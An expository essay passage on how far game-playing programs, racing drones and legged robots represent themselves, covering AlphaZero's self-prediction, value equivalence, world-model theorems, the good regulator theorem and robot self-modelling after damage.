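AlphaZero predicts its own play in three ways. Its value output estimates the results of games it plays against itself. Its move probabilities estimate how often its search will visit each move. Its search simulates games in which the program chooses the moves for both sides. These simulations predict the program's later moves only roughly, because it will search again before making each one and may choose differently.

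AlphaZero's value for a chess position depends on the program as well as the position. Training compares the network's values with the outcomes of AlphaZero's own imperfect games, so a program that made different mistakes would learn different values for the same positions. With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, whoever is playing. AlphaZero's values can fall anywhere between −1 and +1, and a value of 0.3 could in principle express uncertainty about the perfect-play result, but training never compares the value with that result. In the stone game, the finished program's values are exactly the perfect-play results, so its self-predictions match the facts of the game.

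AlphaZero also uses these predictions to guide every search. In its 100-game matches, it resigned once its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 per cent, according to Silver and colleagues. A human player who resigns may be thinking "I am going to lose", but AlphaZero only has to compare its estimate with a threshold.

Nothing in AlphaZero's network identifies which player is AlphaZero. The input grids distinguish only the player to move from the other player, and the search uses the same network to evaluate both players' prospects. Even in a game against Stockfish, the network predicts Stockfish's replies as if AlphaZero were choosing them.

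The man with amnesia misses his medicine because he does not know which person in the world he is. AlphaZero does not need this self-locating knowledge, because the code around the network starts every search from the actual position and plays the move that the search selects. The network's predictions are therefore used to choose moves for the right player.

If we reserved the term "self-model" for systems that identify what they represent as themselves, AlphaZero would have no self-model, but neither would the wheeled robot, which stores a wheel circumference without recording whose wheels it describes. The broader use of the term lets us include such cases, as long as we do not mistake self-prediction for the kind of self-knowledge that Pitt lacks.

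AlphaZero cannot answer questions, so it fails Berglund and colleagues' formal test. Their informal conditions are a fairer test, but AlphaZero has no information about how its developers train and test programs, and so none to apply to itself. It is slightly less clear whether AlphaZero could recognise if it is in training or in a match. Training games contain more random moves than matches do, so some positions are more typical of training, and a network could in principle detect this. But AlphaZero learns only from training games, so it never has both kinds to compare.

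### AlphaStar's timing and strategy

AlphaStar is a harder case because one part of its output concerns its own future behaviour. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it ranked above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, though this does not show that it could beat the best humans. Each of its actions specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when AlphaStar will next observe the game and act. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes this last part as the number of game steps to wait.

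The waiting time AlphaStar chooses is better understood as a commitment than as a prediction. An alarm clock's setting determines when it will ring rather than estimating it, and AlphaStar likewise acts after the chosen delay because the surrounding software carries out the choice. AlphaStar learned first to imitate human play and then to win, and neither stage scored the delay as a forecast of its own behaviour. It can't revise the delay when circumstances change, because it doesn't observe the game while it waits. The wait averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds, and Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar may therefore react late to unexpected events.

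AlphaStar has a value function that predicts its results, but it needs this function only for training. During a match, it runs its policy without the value function or a tree search. Its network could still predict its own play internally, just as some chess networks look ahead without a search, but no part of the playing system is designed to predict AlphaStar's results.

For much of its training, AlphaStar also received a summary of a strategy taken from a human game, such as the first 20 units and buildings that the player constructed, and earned extra reward for following it. Although this summary resembles an own-strategy model, it specifies what AlphaStar should do and contains no estimate of what an opponent could infer. AlphaStar did not receive a summary in its ranked matches against people.

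A predictable strategy can be exploited, so Vinyals and colleagues trained some agents, called main exploiters, specifically to find weaknesses in the current version of AlphaStar. AlphaStar lost games to them and changed its policy in response. It could thus become harder to exploit without representing how its play looks to an opponent. AlphaStar played its ranked matches under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit it in repeated play. They halted one round of testing while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because it had lost its anonymity after 50 games.

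### What is left of the claim

AlphaZero has a model of itself if self-prediction counts as one. It has no body model, but only because it has no body. It also seems to have no model of its own strategy, since it keeps no record of what an opponent has learned about its play, but a program can do very well without one in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. The claim that AlphaZero has no model of itself is both true and informative only when it refers to situational awareness, because AlphaZero has a training history and human overseers but contains no usable information about either.

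AlphaZero is therefore evidence that a system can be highly competent without situational awareness, but not without self-prediction, which it uses to choose every move. Other cases suggest that some tasks don't require self-prediction either. A list of the best move for each pile would win the stone game without predicting anything, and AlphaStar reached an elite level without explicitly forecasting its own results during play. Some tasks require a body model or an own-strategy model and others don't, but board games provide little evidence about either model.

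The narrower claim is still relevant to Carlsmith's argument. A robot can store the size of its wheels, and AlphaZero can predict that it will lose, without either being able to represent what would happen if people switched it off.

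## When training rewards a system for representing itself

AlphaZero's network received no information about its developers or its hardware, so it could not have learned about them. Other systems can often learn such facts, as when a robot discovers how strong its motors are by using them. Whether training leads a system to represent such a fact depends on how much reward the fact helps it earn. Theorists have worked out part of this relationship by studying what a world model can leave out.

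### Value equivalence

Value equivalence is the property of a world model that gives the right value predictions, whatever else it leaves out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea for agents that lack the capacity to model everything around them. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, a standard step in calculating a value function. The update starts from a provisional list of values v, with one number for each state of the environment, and recalculates the value of a state s by looking one step ahead:

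new v(s) = Σ π(a|s) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s, a) · v(s′) ]

The new value of a state is the immediate reward the agent expects plus the value it expects afterwards. The term π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r(s, a) is the reward for doing so, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the possible next states. As the agent repeats the update, the list approaches the policy's true value function.

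Suppose a robot in a doorway follows the policy of driving forward, which earns a reward of 1. It reaches the hall with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays in the doorway. If the provisional values are 5 for the hall and 0 for the doorway, and γ is 0.9, the new value of the doorway is 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0), or 4.6. Now take a false model in which the robot always ends up in a side corridor with a value of 4. The update gives 1 + 0.9 × 4, which is also 4.6, so the planner gets the correct value even though the model mispredicts where the robot goes.

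Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value lists if they produce the same updates for every policy and every list in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and lists can work with any model that is value equivalent to the real environment, so it may as well use the one that is easiest to learn.

The class shrinks as the sets grow. If we add a list in which the hall is worth only 2, the true update for the doorway becomes 2.44 while the false model still gives 4.6, so it drops out. Grimm and colleagues calculated how fast the class shrinks when the rewards are known. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a model's transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. Four sufficiently different policies and five sufficiently different lists leave at most 200 of these free. With the same four policies, ten such lists leave none free, so only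 the true model remains.

Grimm and colleagues also tested whether the principle helps in practice on three small tasks: moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained models with limited capacity, some to give the right updates and others to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Agents that planned with the first kind generally performed better, especially when the models were very small.

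A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), required only that the model give each policy in a chosen set its correct final value, instead of the correct update for arbitrary lists of values. Even if the set includes every possible policy, many different models can qualify, and planning perfectly with any of them produces an optimal policy for the real environment.

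The 2021 theorems show exactly what these models can omit. If the state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy depends only on x, a model can predict anything about y without making planning worse. Grimm and colleagues give the background of an image as an example of y. In chess, x could be the position on the board and y the serial number of the computer. A program whose model changed the serial number at random after every move would play just as well as one with a correct model.

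Grimm and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss pushes its model towards this weaker form of equivalence. But He and colleagues found that the model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly, so it achieves this equivalence only partly.

### When a fact about oneself earns reward

A similar argument applies to facts about the agent. Reward favours representing a fact about oneself only if:

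1. the fact varies across the situations that the system meets in training;
2. the system's input does not already give the fact;
3. the fact changes which action is best.

This rule follows from the arithmetic of expected reward and is not one of Grimm and colleagues' theorems. For example, suppose a robot's motor is equally likely to be strong or weak. Jumping over a gap gives a reward of 10 if the motor is strong and −10 if it is weak, because the robot falls in. Walking around it gives a reward of 2 either way.

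| Policy | Strong motor | Weak motor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always jump | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Always walk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jump if strong, walk if weak | 10 | 2 | 6 |

A robot with no information about its motor's strength does best by always walking, which earns a reward of 2. With that information it earns 6 on average, so the information adds 4. If the robot could get it from a test hop that reduced its reward by 1, it would still earn 5, and training would favour hopping first and remembering the result.

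The advantage disappears if any one condition fails. If every motor is strong during training, the robot can learn to jump every time and earn 10 without keeping any record of its motor's strength. The strong motors have shaped its policy, but nothing inside the robot would change if its motor weakened, so it would keep jumping and lose 10 at every gap. Some designers vary a robot's body during training to prevent this.

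If a gauge feeds the motor's strength into the robot's input, the robot has to respond to the reading but doesn't have to infer or remember the strength. Similarly, MuZero's input in the Atari games included its last 32 actions. Without them, it might have needed to keep its own record of what it had done.

Finally, suppose the reward for jumping with a weak motor is 3 instead of −10. Jumping is then always better than walking, so the robot's average reward is 6.5 whether or not it has information about its motor's strength.

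The value of representing a fact also depends on how uncertain the fact is. If the motor is strong with probability p, a robot without this information averages a reward of 2 or 20p − 10, whichever is larger, and a robot with it averages 2 + 8p. The difference is greatest at p = 0.6, where it is 4.8, and falls to 0.12 at p = 0.99. Training may therefore fail to produce a representation of a rare fault, even if the fault matters a great deal when it happens, because the average gain is small.

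A chess program wins no more games by representing which computer it runs on. Suppose it could be running on either of two computers, and the best move in some position wins 60 per cent of the time on both. The program wins 60 per cent of these games whether or not it has this information. The computer's speed made no difference to the moves in AlphaZero's training games, because the program ran 800 simulations per move however long they took. A program that had to decide how long to search before its time ran out could benefit from an estimate of its own speed, but not from information about who owned the computer.

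Many systems learn from more than reward, which can make more facts worth representing. A network trained to predict value, as AlphaZero's and MuZero's are, can benefit from representing a fact that changes the total reward, even if that fact does not change which action is best. Suppose the robot receives 3 extra points, whatever it does, when its battery is new. Representing the battery's age would not improve the policy, but it would make the network's value predictions more accurate.

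AlphaZero's own playing strength affects the value of a position. But at any point in training, its games come from the current program, so its strength hardly varies from one position to the next. The network can include the effect of its strength in its value estimates for individual positions, so representing that strength as a separate quantity would add little.

### World models in general agents

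Value equivalence shows how much a model can leave out when an agent pursues one objective, but an agent that has to pursue many different goals needs a more complete model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent can see the full state, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

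The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For any goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

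Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.7 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. With goals of depth 10,001, it is at most 0.007. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

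Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose a robot succeeds in climbing a loose step 70 per cent of the time, and we want to find this number without testing the step ourselves. We tell the robot to attempt the climb 10 times and achieve one of two results, either at most r successes or more than r. It has to commit to one with its first action. If r is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 65 per cent, so a perfect agent chooses it. If r is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 62 per cent, so the agent switches to that option. From the switch at 7, we can infer that the chance of success is between about 65 and 74 per cent. More attempts would narrow the range, and we can repeat the procedure for every state and action to recover the whole model.

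Agents were also trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. A simpler version of the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes only for the next state can be optimal even if its policy reveals nothing about the exact probabilities, because it only has to identify the action most likely to succeed.

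Two later papers relax the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can only partly observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of tests, instead of on every goal. Its proof treats each test as a bet. If one option succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, an agent that picks the worse option a tenth of the time succeeds with probability 0.74, which is 7.5 per cent below the best possible result. An agent that stays within this shortfall therefore cannot pick the worse option more than a tenth of the time. To choose well on enough such bets, it has to register the differences that determine which option is better.

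### Whether the model includes the agent

The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns the states of the environment, and whoever applies it decides what counts as a state. If the states are chess positions, the model covers only chess. If they include a robot's battery charge, a sufficiently general robot must have a model of how its actions drain the battery, which is a body model. The theorem applies to the battery in the same way as to a door or a staircase.

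The robot's fixed properties affect the model only through their results. Suppose a robot clears a certain gap in 30 per cent of its jumps. The extracted model contains the number 0.3, but not whether the gap is wide or the motor weak. The theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish these explanations, because the gap and the motor never change in the environment it covers. An engineer would need to distinguish the explanations to know whether a new motor would help.

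The assumption that the agent can see the full state also rules out cases where the robot must infer a hidden motor strength from experience. Nayebi's results on partly visible environments cover these cases. If different histories imply different odds for the robot's future jumps, and the tests reward it for choosing according to those odds, it can perform well on average only if its memory distinguishes those histories. In the earlier example, the robot would have to remember whether its test hop succeeded. A theorem about world models can thus imply that an agent needs a self-model, if the tests depend on the relevant fact about the agent. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

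These results do not require an agent to have situational awareness. The state of the environment does not include the agent's goal, its policy or the training that produced them. Permanent shutdown does not fit the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, because an agent that had been shut down could not reach any other state. The state of another environment could include facts about developers, but an agent would model those facts only to the extent that its goals depended on them, and it would not have to recognise the developers as its own.

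The procedure used by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

The theorem applies even less directly to AlphaZero, which pursues a single goal. Chess also violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, since a pawn cannot move backwards.

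### The good regulator theorem

People sometimes cite an older result to justify much broader claims about models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that controlling anything well requires building a model. They concluded that a brain must model its environment insofar as it keeps its owner alive.

A *regulator* in their theorem chooses actions that combine with the state of some other system to produce an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. Conant and Ashby show that if a good regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, all those responses must lead to the same outcome, since otherwise it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing one of them. The variation is therefore unnecessary,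 and the simplest good regulator always responds to a given state with the same action. They count this regulator as a model of the system because the system's state determines its action.

This is a very weak sense of "model". Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator would qualify even if it did the same thing in every state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a device that just copied the state it was shown would also qualify. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, so it does not have to infer anything.

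Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In their version of the theorem, a model is something an observer attributes to the agent, and it can be trivial.

Wentworth also proves a stronger result for a regulator that meets four conditions: it makes the best possible decisions, it receives information in at least two stages, it is penalized for storing information, and it could face many different decision problems depending on what it learns later. Such a regulator must store the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has seen so far, because it cannot tell in advance which details it will need.

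The jumping robot shows why the variety of problems matters. With the original payoffs, it should jump if the probability of a strong motor is above 0.6. Suppose its experience in the morning implies a probability of either 0.7 or 0.95. It should jump in both cases, so it only has to remember "jump". But suppose it may face a different gap in the afternoon, where walking around has a payoff of 8. It should jump that gap only if the probability is above 0.9, so it has to remember which of the two probabilities applies. Each new kind of gap can force it to store a more precise estimate of its own strength.

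The good regulator theorem does not generally require a regulator to model itself, because the thing it controls is by definition the rest of the system. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The regulator consists of variables in the hunter's brain, and his posture is one of the disturbances the brain has to compensate for. A regulator can also control its own body, as a cow does when it keeps its blood temperature steady. The theorem then links the regulator's actions to the state of the body, but the link is so weak that even a fixed response would satisfy it.

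### Representations that reward does not favour

The three-condition rule describes what reward favours, but a system can also represent things that reward does not favour. In Grimm and colleagues' theory, a complete and accurate model of the environment always belongs to the equivalence class, however few policies and value lists the class has to satisfy. An agent can leave out facts that do not affect value, but reward alone does not penalise it for including them. Limited capacity creates some pressure to leave them out, though this pressure may be weak in a very large network.

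A system can also represent useless facts about itself along with useful ones. Suppose a robot learns to recognise the sound of its motor because the sound reveals whether the motor is weak. If motors from different factories sound slightly different, the robot's internal record of the sound may also reveal where its motor was built, even though where the motor was built never affects the robot's reward.

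Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. They can learn facts about AI systems this way because some of the text describes how developers train, test and deploy AI. Suppose a passage reads "The chatbot had forgotten our conversation because it had no", and the next word is "memory". A model that has learned how chatbots work will predict this word more accurately. Facts about AI can therefore meet all three conditions, with prediction accuracy in place of reward: they vary from one kind of system to another, the preceding words often do not state them, and they change the best prediction.

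This training favours knowing about AI systems, but not necessarily recognising that some of that knowledge applies to the model itself. Later training can teach the model to recognise this. For instance, developers might reward a chatbot for telling users to write down a reminder instead of promising to remember it. The best answer now depends on the chatbot's lack of memory, and the model may already know the relevant facts from its earlier training.

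A system can have situational awareness that doesn't help it perform a particular task. For example, a language model that already knew it was an AI could learn chess and keep that knowledge, even though the knowledge never helped it win a game.

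## What robot controllers represent of their own bodies

Robots have more use for a model of themselves than chess programs do, because a motor can weaken or a leg can break, and the same command then produces a different movement. Such changes can meet the three conditions under which training for reward favours a body model. But several controllers that compete with human experts contain little information about their bodies, because engineers measure the machine beforehand and maintain it.

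### Cars, drones and a table tennis robot

Gran Turismo Sophy, a program from Sony AI, drives cars in a PlayStation racing game, so its "body" exists only in software. Wurman and colleagues described it in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Ten times a second, Sophy receives the car's velocity, rotation and acceleration, the load and slip of its tyres, the course of the road ahead and the positions of nearby cars, and sets the steering and the accelerator or brake. It beat three of the game's best drivers in time trials on three tracks. A team of four Sophy cars lost to four top drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 but, after further training, beat them by 104 to 52 in October.

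The game gives Sophy its exact speed and position, whereas a real vehicle has to estimate them from imperfect sensors. Swift, a racing drone, does this with an onboard camera and motion sensors. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), a later drone-racing paper, Kaufmann and colleagues were the first to defeat champion drone pilots, using Swift. Three champions practised for a week on an indoor course of seven gates and then raced drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time was half a second faster than any human's. Eight of its ten defeats followed collisions with a gate or the other drone.

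The network that flies Swift receives 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, twelve locate the corners of the next gate, and four repeat the network's previous command. The network learned in a simulator, where it earned reward for approaching the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and lost reward for crashing. This training took 50 minutes on one workstation. The designers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the recordings to correct the simulator, and trained the network further.

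These inputs describe where the drone is and how it is moving, but not its weight or the power of its motors. The simulator used to train the network did contain a detailed model of the drone's body, including formulas for the propellers, air resistance and falling battery voltage, but the designers did not install that model on the drone. The network's parameters suit a drone of 870 grams, but the network stores no estimate of that weight. If someone attached a heavier battery, the network would respond to the change in the drone's movement without updating any estimate of its weight.

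A drone from Delft University of Technology has a model of its own body. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes how it won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organisers allowed each drone only one camera and a motion sensor. Its software combines images of the gates with a mathematical model of the drone's motion, so it can still estimate its position when half of its images are corrupted or a turn is too violent for its accelerometers to measure. A small neural network then sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

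A crash could shift the drone's flexible camera mount, causing the software to miscalculate the direction of the gates. The team would then fly the course with one of its safer networks and afterwards search for the camera angle that made the gates appear where the software predicted. This procedure passes both tests for a self-model, because a change in the real angle changes the recorded one, and a wrong record would cause errors in the drone's estimate of its position. However, the update happened between flights, and people decided when to run it.

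The Delft drone beat three human world champions in successive rounds. However, in each of the first two races only one of the two drones finished, and in the final neither recorded a time. The Delft drone's semi-final time of 16.59 seconds was well ahead of the fastest human time in the knockout rounds, 19.14 seconds. It came third in a race between four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid the others.

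Winning a sport is harder for a robot when the opponent chooses every shot. Ace, an eight-jointed table tennis robot from Sony AI, tracks the ball with nine cameras around the court and measures its spin with three more camera systems. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues trained its policies entirely in simulation, on single shots (*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, 2026). They rewarded the policies for returning the ball with a desired spin or placement rather than for winning, because they had no good model of how a human opponent would respond. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against serious competitive players and lost both of its matches against professionals.

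Ace then improved, winning at least one match against seven of the eight ranked professionals it played in nine sessions between February and April 2026, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) counts eight victories over nine players, apparently because one player took part twice. Five of the sessions had no outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won all its matches against two women, Miyuu Kihara and the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano, but only half its matches against one man and a third against another. Hirano estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men.

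Only Sophy, which raced in a video game, was clearly better than the best humans. Swift and the Delft drone were superhuman in the narrow sense that they were faster than champions on particular courses, but both crashed often enough that the outcome of a race was uncertain. Ace plays at a professional level but is not yet superhuman.

Some of this success comes from quick reactions. Swift takes about 40 milliseconds to turn what it senses into a command, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes another learned policy that won time trials against the three pilots Swift raced. It too reacted faster than the humans, and it received nearly exact position data from a motion-capture system. Because of these advantages, the lap times overstate how much better the policy is at choosing a course.

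Ace carries more information about its body than Swift does. Every 32 milliseconds, its policy outputs the next target position for the joints. Conventional software plans a movement to that position and a second movement that would bring the arm to rest afterwards. If either would make the arm hit the table or itself, the software stops the arm along a path it has already found to be safe. This check relies on a record of the arm's shape and limits, and an inaccurate record would make it reject the wrong movements. Ace doesn't update the record itself, so if the arm bent, the software would go on using the old shape until an engineer corrected it.

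### Training over randomized physics

A simulator never matches a real machine exactly. Designers can make the simulator more accurate, as Swift's did, or use *domain randomization*, which varies the simulated physics from one training run to the next. The robot might have a weaker motor in one run and a heavier load in another. The real robot is likely to fall somewhere within the range of variations, so a policy that can cope with the whole range will probably work on it.

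A robot's control policy may or may not need to represent the robot's body. Suppose a drone weighs 10 newtons and a command of 10 should produce 10 newtons of thrust, but its motors deliver only 80 per cent of the commanded thrust. A controller with no memory always commands 10 plus 5 for every metre the drone is below its target height. The drone sinks until it is half a metre too low, where the command is 12.5 and the thrust is 10 newtons, and it hovers there. The controller keeps the drone in the air, though below its target height, without storing anything about the weak motors.

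A second controller keeps a running command in memory and gradually raises it while the drone is too low. The command settles at 12.5 with the drone at the right height. The stored command contains information about the motors, because it would have been 10 if they had worked properly. It also controls the drone, so increasing it would make the drone rise.

Randomized training can produce either kind of controller. Bahnam and colleagues mostly varied each physical parameter by 30 to 50 per cent while training their drone's networks. The networks only map the current estimate of the drone's state to motor commands, so they resemble the controller without memory. Each network flew 100 simulated flights with every parameter varied by up to 30 per cent, and the networks completed the course about 90 per cent of the time. During the fastest real lap, the forces measured on the drone sometimes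 fell outside that range, but the drone kept flying.

This robustness reduced speed. The more cautious networks were slower, and the fastest network trained with narrower ranges for several parameters. A policy that has to suit many possible bodies cannot fully exploit the strengths of any one of them. It could avoid some of this loss by inferring which body it has, if it has time to gather the evidence.

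### A hand with memory

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy with memory to control a five-fingered hand across a very wide range of simulated physics. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulator setting and widens the range of each parameter as the policy improves. Conventional software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. The real hand solved only about a fifth of the most thoroughly scrambled cubes, so the result was not superhuman.

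The policy's memory continued to change after training, although its parameters were fixed. Akkaya and colleagues found "clear signs of emergent meta-learning", meaning that the policy had learned how to adapt to a new setting during use. In simulation, it flipped the cube faster after several flips. When the researchers erased its memory or changed the simulated physics, it slowed down and then sped up again.

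They also disabled a randomly chosen joint partway through a run. The policy again slowed down and then partly recovered. The joint stayed broken, so something in the policy's memory must have changed to help it work with the damaged hand. That change may have been a record of which joint had failed, but a memory of which finger movements had recently worked could produce the same recovery.

Akkaya and colleagues used probes to find out what the memory contained, as other researchers have done with AlphaZero's activations. The probes could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The cube's size is a fact about the hand's environment, not its body, so this result supports the idea that the policy identifies its circumstances but does not show that it has a body model.

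### A walking robot that feels its load

The mixture of body and environment is easier to see in a walking robot. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a two-stage training method called Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) to teach a four-legged robot to cross sand, mud, pebbles and other difficult ground.

In the first stage, the simulator provides 17 values that a real robot could not sense directly. Three describe the robot's mass and how it is distributed, twelve give the strength of each motor, and two give the friction and height of the ground. A neural network compresses these values into eight numbers, which the walking policy receives along with the positions and speeds of the joints. Training adjusts the network and the policy together to increase reward, so the eight numbers tend to retain information that helps the robot walk.

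In the second stage, another network, called the adaptation module, learns to estimate the same eight numbers from the robot's movements and commands over the past half-second. For example, a heavily loaded leg moves less than usual in response to a command, which is evidence about the load. The real robot has only this estimate, which the module updates ten times a second while the policy sets the joint positions a hundred times a second. The robot walked outdoors without further training.

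These numbers are a body model in a limited sense. If a motor weakens or someone puts a load on the robot's back, the estimate can change, and the robot then walks differently. But the estimate can also change when the robot steps onto slippery ground, so a single number may depend on both the body and the terrain. The hovering drone's stored command is similarly ambiguous, because it would also settle at 12.5 if the motors were perfect and the drone carried an extra load of 2.5 newtons.

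As value equivalence would suggest, telling the two causes apart can increase the controller's reward only if they call for different actions, such as putting down the load or going in for repair.

*SkyDreamer* trains a racing drone's world model to estimate facts available only from the simulator, including the drone's position and some of its physical properties. Engineers can read these estimates separately because of this extra training target, not because of any reward for flying well.

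### Two answers to damage

A broken leg is a harder test than a heavy load, because the robot's training may never have included that kind of damage. Researchers have proposed two main responses. The robot can identify the damage and plan around it, or it can search for movements that still work without diagnosing the damage.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson took the first approach in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Their four-legged robot had information about its parts but not about how they fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It then chose a next movement for which the remaining candidates predicted very different results, so that the outcome would rule out more of them. After about 16 movements, it used the best candidate to work out a gait in simulation, then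 tried that gait on its real body. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and found a new gait.

Hod Lipson's group has since replaced these hand-built simulations with neural networks. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a robot arm that learns from cameras which points in space its body will occupy for any setting of its joints. It detects damage when its predictions become less accurate. It then searches for the joint settings whose predicted shape best matches the current camera images. If those settings always put one joint at the same angle, that joint has probably jammed. The arm can then update its self-model from a few new observations.

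The legged robot in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) learns a model of its own movements using only a camera on its body. When the researchers replaced its right hind leg with a damaged one, this self-model no longer predicted its movements correctly. A second network estimated from the camera images how the robot had moved, and the robot retrained its self-model until the model's predictions matched those estimates.

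The amount of data needed to update a self-model after damage depends on the robot and the damage. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal version 2025), Lipson's group bent one part of a robot arm and retrained the arm's self-model with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new data points. The shape represented by the updated model moved towards the arm's new, bent shape.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully and colleagues argued that an injured animal learns to limp by trying different ways of moving until one works, without first diagnosing its injury. Their six-legged robot recovered from damage in less than two minutes "without requiring self-diagnosis or pre-specified contingency plans". It coped with five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, and the same method let a robot arm cope with 14 different combinations of faulty joints.

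Before any damage occurs, a computer simulates the intact robot and collects about 13,000 gaits that use the legs in different ways, with a predicted speed for each. Suppose the damaged robot tries the gait with the highest prediction, 0.30 metres per second, and reaches only 0.05. It lowers its predictions for that gait and for similar ones, which probably rely on the same leg. The highest remaining prediction is 0.26, and the robot reaches 0.24 when it tries that gait. The search stops once a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait, so it would stop here.

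The robot never works out which leg has broken, but it does have another kind of self-model, because it has a list of predictions about its own speed. After damage, it revises these predictions as it tests them and uses them to choose what to try next. The method also depends on a model of the intact robot's body, which the designers used to create the list.

*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes an earlier method with features of both approaches. The method keeps the model of the intact robot and learns where the model's predictions can no longer be trusted. It needed 25 tests on a six-legged robot and about 20 minutes of computing. The paper compares this to a patient in pain, who needs a doctor to find the cause but can usually predict which movements will hurt.

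When a robot learns by trial and error, somebody may have to carry it back to its starting point after each attempt. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a method that removes this need. The damaged robots chose from hundreds of behaviours prepared with a simulator of the intact body, and learned while they carried out their task. Without human help, they recovered most of their ability to move among obstacles.

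We cannot use these numbers to rank the two approaches, because the robots, the damage and the measures of success all differ. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) suggests when each is likely to work better. Self-modelling can require a lot of data, but it can handle very large changes to the body. Methods that adapt the controller directly often depend on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like the simulation of the intact one.

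A robot can also use an accurate self-model for more than one task. If it has to climb stairs and lift boxes as well as walk, a new round of trial and error for each task could take more effort than a single diagnosis.

### Brooks and intelligence without representation

Cully's robot can do without a diagnosis, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had argued more radically in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that explicit models of the world "simply get in the way" of simple kinds of intelligence. "It turns out to be better to use the world as its own model," he wrote. A robot can look at the world whenever it needs to, so it does not have to keep an internal copy that may go out of date.

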